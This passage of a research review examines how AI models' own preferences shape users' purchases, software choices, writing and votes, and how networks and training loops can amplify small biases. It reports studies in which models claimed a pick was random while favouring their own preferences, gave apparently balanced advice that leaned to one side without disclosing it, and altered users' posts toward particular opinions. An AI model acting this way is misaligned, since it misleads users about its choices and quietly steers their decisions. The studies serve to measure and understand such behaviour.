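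*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences affect their choices even when the user asks for a random one. The researchers first asked models how much they favoured various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated more highly. They still did so when they had access to a computer's clock, which they could have used to make a random choice, and they mostly told the user that the pick was random. A user who asks for a random pick is nearly indifferent between the options, so even a small bias in the model can determine what the user does.

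Biases can differ between models from different companies. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models did not favour OpenAI in this way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers note that many of the biases they measured were small and that some of their tasks were artificial.

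Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that models are more likely to show a preference when they have to choose one option than when the favoured outcome is only a reward for good work. However, in an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Advice on contested questions

Many users have an opinion before they ask for advice, so a model's preference may have to compete with theirs. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models, ranging from whether governments should cancel student debt to which tools a small software team should use. The researchers first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they presented it with a user who leaned toward one side or the other and asked for help thinking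 the question through.

Two other models scored how far each reply supported either side, from −4 to 4. A positive score means that the reply supported the side the model had chosen. Let a be the score when the user agrees with the model, and b the score when the user disagrees. The researchers calculated two measures:

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always supports the user scores 4 when the user agrees with it and −4 when the user disagrees, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that always argues fully for its own side scores 4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen a single repository over several for a small team's code. Its reply scored 2.0 when the user agreed and 2.5 when the user disagreed, so its own influence was 2.25 and its ask influence was −0.25,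 meaning the user's opinion barely affected which side the advice supported.

All six models could set their own preference aside when a user asked for the best argument for a given position. In this *advocacy* condition, ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was close to zero. When the user asked for help thinking a question through, ask influence fell and own influence rose. When the user also had to make the decision in real life, ask influence fell by another half point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. Tests of political even-handedness often ask a model to argue for each side in turn. These results show that a model can pass such a test and still favour one side when it gives advice.

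The models gave that advice in very different ways. The first three columns below cover public policy questions where the user wanted help thinking but did not have to make the decision. The last column covers all topics.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
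| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT showed weak preferences on policy, in that they mostly gave way when the user objected. Grok often kept its position. Claude and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict, apparently for different reasons. When the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%. An even-handed reply can therefore come from a model with a strong preference or from one with hardly any.

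Policy was also where models pushed their own side least, and they pushed hardest on moral dilemmas. The models didn't all choose the same sides, so on some questions only people who use the same company's model get the same lean.

A model can have a preference that doesn't show in its replies. Ministral followed users' political opinions almost completely, yet the researchers could identify which side it had chosen from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. They then altered the internal activity of the three models with public weights to counteract each model's own side. This reversed the advice from Qwen and Ministral but had almost no effect when the models were asked to argue for a given position. Whether a preference affects the reply seems to depend on the kind of request.

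Models rarely said that they had a view. When the user leaned against a model's side, 46% of replies criticised only the user's position, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. Across both cases, 85% of these critical replies did not state a view as the model's own. That figure includes some open disagreement. Grok, for example, began every reply about cancelling student debt with "No" but almost never described such verdicts as its own opinion. The researchers also found replies that appeared balanced while favouring one side, which are harder to notice.

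Every request in the experiment stated the user's opinion, so the results do not show what happens to people without one, whom a weak lean should affect most. The researchers also used only one English template for each kind of request. Most importantly, they measured replies and recruited no users. Grok's own influence of 1.52 measures how far its advice tilted toward its side, but not whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

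## How model preferences reach purchases, software, writing and votes

Whether a model's preference changes what people buy, build, write or vote for depends largely on how much of the choice they leave to the model. A voter who asks a chatbot about an election may act on the answer days later, after hearing from friends, newspapers and the parties.

When a user delegates a choice to a model, the model's pick nearly always takes effect, even if she would have chosen differently. If an agent buys product A for 45% of its customers, and only 30% would have bought it themselves, the agent has changed what at least 15% of customers bought.

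### Shopping by agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES for their paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* In each trial, a model saw eight products in two rows of four, with their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The researchers told the model that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to buy one item that would suit a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers shuffled the positions between trials, so no product benefited from its place on the page.

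Given the same products, the models made different choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler. If a million customers delegated the watch purchase, moving them all from GPT-4.1 to Claude would sell about 200,000 more Fitbit Inspires. This estimate doesn't depend on what the customers would have bought for themselves, but the experiment included no human shoppers, so it can't show how far either model's choices differ from theirs.

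In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues also varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels at random. They then estimated how much each feature added to or subtracted from a product's score U, assuming that the model picks product j with probability

P(j) = e^(Uj) / (e^(U1) + e^(U2) + … + e^(U8))

The table applies their estimates to a product that starts with a 10% chance of being the model's pick.

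| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains 0.1 in its average rating | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

With Claude, a seller in the top row could charge a little over twice as much as one in the bottom row and still sell as often. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right.

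Position effects cancel out across products in this experiment because the positions were random. In a real shop, a ranking algorithm might put the same product in the top row for most customers. A model that prefers the top row would then favor whichever product the shop placed there, and a stronger preference would benefit that product more.

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, but the official release clearly favoured the top row. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper both changed, although the products on offer were the same. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when the researchers repeated their tests after about seven weeks. A model preference can therefore stay steady until a company replaces the model, and then change for all its customers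 in one day.

The models' preference for certain positions also persisted despite instructions. Telling them to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini. Telling them to put price first made them much more sensitive to price, but some position effect remained. This preference isn't weak in either sense defined earlier, since it shifts the odds a great deal and persists when the user objects.

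Sellers can exploit these preferences. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite the description of one product in each category, using only its real features. In three-quarters of cases this made no detectable difference to sales. But a new description for one mousepad raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same description raised its share by about 5 points with Claude and by 2 with Gemini, which could be chance.

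ACES involved no real money and tested models from 2025. Real customers often state a budget or a brand, and the same models followed such instructions almost perfectly. The results therefore apply best to purchases such as staplers and toilet paper, where people don't care enough to specify what they want.

### What a coding agent installs

Coding agents already carry out choices like these in real projects. Many of the other results that Ong and Vikati recorded in February 2026 were more lopsided than the database picks. To test and publish code automatically, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 replies (94%). For payments, it chose Stripe in 64 of 70 (91%) and wrote its own code in the other six. Redux, a popular tool for managing data inside a web application, was never its first choice.

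The three versions of Claude that Ong and Vikati tested agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories, but where they disagreed, the differences could be sharp. For software that lets a JavaScript program exchange data with a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose a tool called Prisma 79% of the time in one test project, Opus 4.5 chose it 40% of the time, and Opus 4.6 never did. Otherwise, the models chose Drizzle, a newer tool. Each percentage is based on at most 15 replies, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is hard to explain by chance. Ong and Vikati found several cases like this and suspect that newer models choose newer tools because their training data is more recent.

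Amplifying, the organisation behind that study, later repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that GitHub Actions and Stripe were now the pick in every reply in their categories, and that Fable chose Drizzle over Prisma by 13 to 1. Six categories had a different winner from the original study. The largest change was that 21% of Fable's picks were to write its own code instead of installing a product, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5.

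Part of this lean comes from practical obstacles. According to one of its replies, Fable wrote a simple login system because Supabase needed an account and access keys that only the user could create. It arranged the code so that switching to Supabase later would mean replacing only one file. In about a third of its home-made solutions, Fable named a commercial product as the eventual replacement. If programmers follow that advice, some of the lost sales are only delayed, much as employees who had to sign up for a pension eventually caught up with those enrolled automatically.

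Agents from different companies have different preferences. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's agent, Codex, in 12 categories. They had the same top pick in seven, and in six of those it was custom code. Two of the widest gaps involved products that the agents' makers had bought. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of replies about testing new features, while Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of replies about running JavaScript, compared with 13% for Codex. Amplifying notes that differences in documentation or training data could produce the same pattern. The comparison can't show that ownership caused these gaps, because it has only 30 replies per agent for Bun and no results from before the purchases.

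Amplifying sells private versions of these tests to companies that want agents to pick their products, and those companies will pay more if they believe that agents decide what programmers use. Its counts are still useful, but its claim that the agent's defaults "become the defaults" needs separate evidence.

### Checks from academic studies

Academic researchers with no such product to sell have found similar preferences in older models. For *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 small Python tasks and told them to use an external library, a package of ready-made code. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Most models used pandas, a 2010 library for handling tables of data, in more than half of the tasks. None used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose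 popularity was growing twice as fast. When the researchers asked for the initial code for a web server, the models used Flask in 88% of replies and its newer rival FastAPI in 9%.

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, asked six models 112 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The external libraries in the models' replies had a median age of almost eight years, and most were popular and well maintained.

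A preference for old, popular libraries may serve users well, since these libraries tend to be reliable and many programmers know them. Models may also write working code more reliably with them. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written programs worked much more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche ones. A user who wants a program that runs may therefore be better off with the model's usual choice, even if a human expert would have chosen something else.

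Twist and colleagues also gave the models five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading system that must react very quickly, and let them choose the language. Python was the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. Yet when the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, Python seldom came near the top. The language a model ranked first matched the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A programmer who asks a model for advice may therefore get a different answer from one who delegates the work, and a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to which language it will use.

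### From installed tools to adoption

All these studies count what models pick. Those picks affect a tool's market share only if agents work on many projects and programmers keep what the agents install.

Agents take part in many new software projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces of agents in 12,794 public projects created after August 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. These traces included configuration files for agents and changes with an agent as author. At least 72% of the new projects had them, compared with 26% of older ones. Reach among the new projects is therefore more than twice the 30% assumed in the earlier PostgreSQL example, but it is divided among several companies' agents, and the traces can't show who chose the tools.

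Agents have much less to choose in established projects, where they mostly use what is already there and earlier human choices decide much of the result. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents had proposed to popular projects. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new library to the project's list of requirements. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the few dozen that Twist and colleagues found in isolated tasks.

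Twist and Zhang also provide rare data on whether people accept the libraries that agents add. Projects accepted 198 of the 345 proposals that added a library (57%), compared with 73% of all the agents' proposals. Reviewers may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to the library, but the figures show that people don't always accept an agent's choices when they check its work. A person building an application alone is more likely to keep whatever the agent installed.

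Evidence on whether the tools models prefer are gaining users is mixed. Robbes and colleagues compared the languages in new and old projects that used agents. Python and JavaScript had gained ground, as the models' preferences would predict. But Rust had gained most, and none of the models tested by Twist and colleagues chose it even once for the five projects that suited it. Newer models may have different preferences, or programmers may be asking for Rust by name. The mix of projects has also changed, since a very large share of the new ones are tools for AI agents. According to AI News (2026), TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, became GitHub's most used language in August 2025, just as agents were spreading. Without a comparison group, the timing doesn't show that agents were responsible.

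The growing tendency to write custom code should eventually reduce software sales. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. Over the same period, however, purchased software gained a larger share of American investment, and installations of the commercial products the paper tracked grew. Malo and colleagues conclude that the ability to build has grown but no broad change in buying is visible yet. The survey also doesn't measure model preferences, because a manager who decides to build a tool and then uses an agent to do it has made that choice herself.

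There is therefore strong evidence that coding agents favor certain tools and reach many programmers, but weak evidence that programmers adopt the tools the agents favor. To measure adoption, researchers could randomly assign different agents to similar programmers and record which tools their projects still use a year later.

### Summaries that sell

A summary gives the model less control than delegation does, because the user still makes the decision. But the model selects the information she uses. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had 70 people read original product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

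The researchers found that summaries often changed the tone of the text they condensed, and in this case made it more positive. Nobody had told the models to sell anything, so the result is more relevant to the argument about weak preferences than an experiment with a deliberately biased tool would be. The difference of 32 percentage points is larger than the typical effect of a default.

The study had only 70 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller, and participants could say they would buy a headset without having to pay for one. A lean toward positive summaries also favours every product the model describes. It could increase total spending without shifting sales from one company to another, unless the model describes some brands more favourably than others.

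### Writing with an assistant

Many writing programs offer to finish a sentence as the user types. A user who accepts the suggestion lets the program supply the wording and perhaps some of the content. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set up to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

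Researchers at Cornell University extended this work to subjects on which people might have firmer views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its position in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

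The researchers also showed some participants similar arguments as ordinary text, and these had less influence than the assistant's suggestions. New information therefore can't account for the whole effect. One plausible explanation is that people who build an argument from suggested sentences come to see it as their own.

These experiments show that a biased writing tool can change opinions, but the researchers chose the bias and made it consistent. Ordinary assistants have weaker biases, and if one suggests arguments for different sides to different users, much of its influence cancels out. They also adapt to what the user has already written, which should reduce their influence on people who begin with a clear view.

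Writing can spread a model's lean even if the writer's own opinion doesn't change. If she accepts a suggested sentence because it saves time, her readers still see it under her name. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now draft or edit text with AI, and that the models tend toward particular words and tones. It describes the result as a distortion in how readers perceive writers and their views.

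### Ordinary conversation

In an ordinary conversation, users ask the model questions, judge the answers, and make their own decisions in their own words. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people are poor evidence about these conversations, because most people who ask about a policy get a reply that nobody designed to change their minds.

Luettgau and colleagues studied the more usual case in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, some participants researched political issues by talking to an AI model and others by searching the internet. Both groups' knowledge increased by the same amount. This held across issues and models, and the researchers found no sign that chatbots left people with more false beliefs than internet searches did.

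Search is the right comparison for uptake, because most people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have looked elsewhere. But the trials measured whether people believed true and false statements. Two people can know the same facts about a tax and disagree about whether to raise it, and a model could influence their views without telling either of them anything false.

An earlier experiment did find a change in how people meant to vote. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three models, none of which had instructions to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The experiment compared the same people's answers before and after a conversation, so some of them may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted,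 and it did not measure how they went on to vote.

How much a null result rules out also depends on the size of the study. Suppose a trial puts 1,400 people in each of two groups and asks a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided. It has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, but only about an 8% chance of detecting one of a single point. Such a trial can rule out a large effect on each user, but not the one-point shift that would matter across a whole electorate.

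### Voting advice in the Netherlands

The Dutch general election of 29 October 2025 was a good test of whether these small effects might matter. Twenty-seven parties were on the ballot, and many had similar programmes. Dutch voters have long used online guides such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask for their views on various statements and calculate which parties agree with them most. By 2025, voters could ask a chatbot instead.

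Eight days before the vote, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a test of four chatbots. It had given them profiles of voters with particular political views, asked which party each voter should choose, and compared the answers with those of the two established voting guides. In more than 56% of answers, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first: the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Green and Labour parties. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of its answers. Some other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. The regulator warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice.

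This is a strong lean by the definition used so far, but its direction is less simple than that of a lean toward PostgreSQL because the two parties are on opposite sides of Dutch politics. A conservative voter who might have suited the CDA could end up with the PVV, while a progressive voter could end up with GroenLinks-PvdA. The lean is uniform in that it favours two large, well-known parties over smaller parties with similar politics, but it could have almost no effect on the balance between left and right.

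In a survey by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, only about one in ten people said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on the election. The survey measured intentions, so the number who actually asked could have been higher or lower. Those who did ask might also have consulted a voting guide, or wanted only a summary of a party's plans.

The election went badly for both of the parties that the chatbots favoured.

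| Party | Seats before | Seats after |
|---|---|---|
| D66 (centrist liberals) | 9 | 26 |
| PVV | 37 | 26 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 25 | 20 |
| CDA | 5 | 18 |

We can't tell from the seat totals whether the advice had an effect, because we don't know how the parties would have done without chatbots. The two favoured parties lost 16 seats between them, and the party that the chatbots almost never recommended more than tripled its total. But the PVV, which lost 11 seats, might have lost 12 without the advice. The previous government had also collapsed after the PVV left it, and campaigns, debates and news coverage reached far more voters than chatbots did.

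About 10.6 million people voted. If a tenth of them asked a chatbot and 5% of those switched to one of the two favoured parties as a result, the advice changed about 53,000 votes. A seat in the Dutch parliament takes about 70,000, so the effect could be hard to see among the much larger changes in the table. But it would still have been larger than the roughly 30,000 votes by which D66 finished ahead of the PVV, and the largest party normally takes the lead in forming a government. The chatbots' lean toward the PVV might have narrowed that margin.

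To find out whether it did narrow the gap, researchers would need to compare similar voters with and without the advice. They could have invited undecided voters at random to ask either a chatbot or one of the established guides, and then asked everyone how they had voted. If a tenth of the electorate used chatbots and 5% of them followed the advice, the effect on the national result would be half a percentage point. The effect would be ten times as large among the people who asked a chatbot, so a trial would be much more likely to detect it there.

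## How networks and repeated copying enlarge a small bias

So far, each choice that a model changes has counted once. A voter who follows a chatbot's advice adds one vote to a party's total, and a programmer who accepts a model's suggestion of PostgreSQL adds one project that uses it. But the voter may repeat the advice to friends, and another programmer may copy the project. When people's choices depend on what others say or do, a lean can reach people who never use the model, and its total effect can exceed the choices it changed directly. How much the effect grows depends on how readily people copy one another and how firmly they hold to their own preferences.

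### When a model edits what people post

Some social networks offer to polish a post before the user publishes it. LinkedIn had such a tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. These tools are supposed to leave the writer's opinion unchanged. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave it unchanged.

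Nine models rewrote human-written posts from Twitter (now X) about six subjects, after being asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished version. In a second task, the models turned written arguments into posts. The two tasks covered 13 subjects in all, and the models were instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Software then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one.

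All the models were biased, in largely similar ways across companies. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts on five of the six Twitter subjects, including feminism and abortion, more favourable to the subject, and made posts about atheism less favourable to it. These results exclude edits that reversed a post's position, because few users would publish them. Such reversals were common for some models.

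| Original post → edited post | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Against feminism → in favour | 61% | 19% |
| In favour of feminism → against | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Against acknowledging climate change → in favour | 57% | 15% |
| In favour of acknowledging climate change → against | 6% | 0.6% |
| In favour of atheism → against | 19% | 1.5% |
| Against atheism → in favour | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Some reversals look like misread sarcasm. One user mocked alarm about melting ice and gave the post a climate hoax tag. A Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere warning with a tag calling for climate action. The writer would probably notice that change but might miss a slightly warmer tone.

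The scoring software agreed with human labels on 87% of the original Twitter posts, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge the edited ones. The software might mistake politeness for support, since a polite version of an angry post can sound more favourable. In one reassuring check, the researchers told Gemma to take various ideological viewpoints, and the measured biases moved in the directions they expected.

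The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited posts. On atheism, the models tended to express a favourable opinion when asked but to edit posts in the other direction.

### How a network repeats the bias

To work out what such edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In every round she reads her neighbours' posts and updates her opinion:

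new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts

The number λ is her stubbornness. At λ = 1 she ignores everyone else, and at λ = 0 she gives her innate opinion no weight. The AI comes in between the neighbours' opinions and their posts. If a neighbour's opinion is x, the post expresses

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls other opinions toward ν. The AI therefore has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everybody listens to and who never changes his mind.

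Suppose λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, and innate opinions average 0.5. Editing moves the average post by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03, which is the one-off bias. People give posts 80% of the weight, so their average opinion rises by 0.024 after one round. In the next round they write from those slightly higher opinions, and the AI edits their posts upward again. Each rise is 72% of the previous one (0.8 × 0.9), giving 0.024, 0.017, 0.012 and so on. The rises add up to 0.024 / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.086, nearly three times the one-off bias.

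In general,

lasting shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This formula is exact if everybody is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, and the AI edits every post. The shift exceeds the one-off bias when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If the AI's pull is weak, m is close to 1, so λ must be less than about a half. The table varies only stubbornness and keeps the other numbers from the example.

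| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Lasting shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

With stubborn people, the network shrinks the bias.

The bias also affects people who never use the tool, because they read the same posts. If a random 60% of users had their posts edited, the average one-off bias in the example would fall from 0.03 to 0.018. The lasting shift would fall proportionally less, from 0.086 to about 0.058, and users and non-users would share it equally.

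Uniformity matters here as much as it did for simple addition. If half the posts passed through an AI with ν = 0.8 and the other half through one with ν = 0.2, the average opinion in the example would stay at 0.5. Innate opinions never change in this model, so the average would also drift back to 0.5 if the platform withdrew a tool that had shifted it.

### Where the factor of 8.9 comes from

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula for f with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. With 60% of users editing their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The absolute shift was largest when innate opinions were almost balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side.

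The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings, and low stubbornness is a major reason it is so high. In the linear version, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give the posts they read at least about nine times the weight of their own starting view. The fitted curves don't have to obey this limit exactly, but it indicates how impressionable the population must be. Even with a high factor, the shift can be small if the one-off bias is tiny.

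Other assumptions also raise the estimate: users of the tool accept every edit, readers take every post as the writer's real opinion even if it sounds like AI, and nobody hears about abortion from newspapers, doctors or family. One assumption, that edits change only what readers think, lowers the estimate, because in the experiments with biased writing assistants the writers' own opinions moved too. The same equations describe an AI that explains other people's posts to readers, as Grok does on X.

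### Weak biases over many generations

A bias can also grow as people pass something on over time. Children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Linguists call this *iterated learning* and have studied whether a slight bias in each learner produces a slight or a strong pattern in the language.

How much repeated copying enlarges a small bias depends on how learners resolve doubt. Suppose a language has two words for the same thing, A and B, and each family uses one. Nine times in ten, a child hears enough to know which word her parents use. Otherwise she can't tell from what she hears, and a slight bias leads her to consider A 51% likely. If she always picks the likelier word, she picks A whenever she is in doubt. In each generation, about a tenth of the families still using B then switch to A, and none switch back. Even if every family starts with B, only about 0.5%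 still use it after 50 generations. The result would be the same if she considered A 99% likely, because she would still pick A whenever she was in doubt.

Now suppose that a child in doubt picks at random, choosing A 51% of the time and B 49%. Families switch in both directions, and in the long run 51% of them use A, so copying reproduces the bias without enlarging it.

In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths proposed that cultural transmission could explain the properties of languages without strong innate constraints. An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a worked example. A language in their model has four meanings and puts each into one of four classes, much as English verbs form the past tense in different ways. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular, with every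 meaning in the same class. Learners are slightly biased toward regularity. Before hearing any examples, they consider each of these four languages 1.7 times as likely as a completely irregular one. Each learner then hears a few examples, 5% of them wrong, and picks the most likely language.

| | Chance that the language is completely regular |
|---|---|
| If all 256 languages were equally likely | 1.6% |
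| Learners' initial bias | 2.3% |
| After many generations, 10 examples per learner | 58% |
| After many generations, 6 examples per learner | 70% |
| After many generations, 3 examples per learner | 84% |

The bias has more effect when learners hear fewer examples, just as an assistant's preference has more effect when the user gives few instructions. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains that in the 2007 model the strength of the bias doesn't affect which languages emerge, as long as some bias exists. With learners who sample, however, the figure would stay at 2.3% no matter how many examples they heard, because chains of such learners end up matching their initial bias, as Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2005.

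Experiments with people show that small tendencies can become obvious over a chain of learners or copyists. In one that Kirby describes, each participant copied an abstract drawing by the previous participant. The drawings stayed as complex as the first when participants could see the one they were copying, but became steadily simpler when the researchers took it away as soon as the participant began to draw. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews two experiments in which adults passed on a small artificial language. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

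These results don't establish which kind of learner people are, because a chain of samplers also moves toward whatever its members favour. This shift can take several generations to become visible. The experiments do show that testing one person once can miss a tendency that matters in the long run.

### The loop through training data

Language models learn from text that people and, increasingly, other models have written. This could create a feedback loop. If coding agents favour PostgreSQL, more public projects will use it, and the next models' training data will contain even more of it.

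Gu and colleagues suspect that such a loop favours popular programming tools, and they measured one part of it. The best of their five models, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of 3,011 programming problems on its first attempt in Python, compared with 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two rarely used languages. Many failures in those languages were code that would not compile, which suggests that the model's training data included too little code in them. But it solved 77% of the problems in Go and 71% in Rust, which are also less common than Python. Its success rate therefore dropped mainly in very rare languages, although some of the weaker models did much worse in Rust.

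The rest of the loop is inference. Gu and colleagues did not measure whether programmers abandon a language because AI writes it badly, or whether the next models favour it less as a result. They acknowledge that nobody has separated the effect of AI from the advantages that popular languages already had. Some evidence on coding agents also counts against the loop, such as newer versions of Claude switching to Drizzle and the growth of Rust.

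The difference between the two kinds of learner helps show when the loop would enlarge a bias. Suppose that 60% of public projects use tool A, and that half of all new projects leave the choice to a model. A model that picks A as often as it appears in the training text picks it 60% of the time, so A's share doesn't change. A model that always picks the most common tool raises A's share of new projects to 80% (half of 60% plus half of 100%). If 60% of the people who choose for themselves still want A, the share stays at 80% however many times the developer retrains the model. If they instead choose A at the rate of its latest share of new projects, that share rises to 90%, then 95%, and approaches 100%.

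Current assistants probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of model. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) cite several studies in which post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made output less varied. This would bring models closer to always picking the most common option. Peter and colleagues also suggest that a feedback loop between users and models may narrow output further, but they did not test for one.

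Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a closed version of the loop by training two small models on model-written text for ten generations. In each generation they restarted from the same original model and trained it on 50,000 passages from the previous generation, so changes could carry over only through the text. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and verbs became more regular, as in the human chains.

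Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70% of passages that another model rated most useful to a reader prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. The experiment resembles a worst case, because no new human writing entered the chain after the start, whereas companies can filter their training data and add new human text.

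### Shared and personal writing assistants

Retraining on users' text can also weaken a bias. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) modelled writers who each have a preferred style but move partway toward their assistant's. They compared a shared assistant that never changes, a shared one that its developer retrains on the writers' output, and personal assistants that each learn partly from one writer.

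A single habit illustrates the difference. Suppose one author prefers to use a certain phrase in 10% of the places where it would fit, and another in 30%. Their assistant uses it in 60%, and each author settles halfway between her own preference and the assistant's.

| | First author | Second author | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Shared assistant that never changes | 35% | 45% | 40% |
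| Shared assistant retrained on both authors' text | 15% | 25% | 20% |

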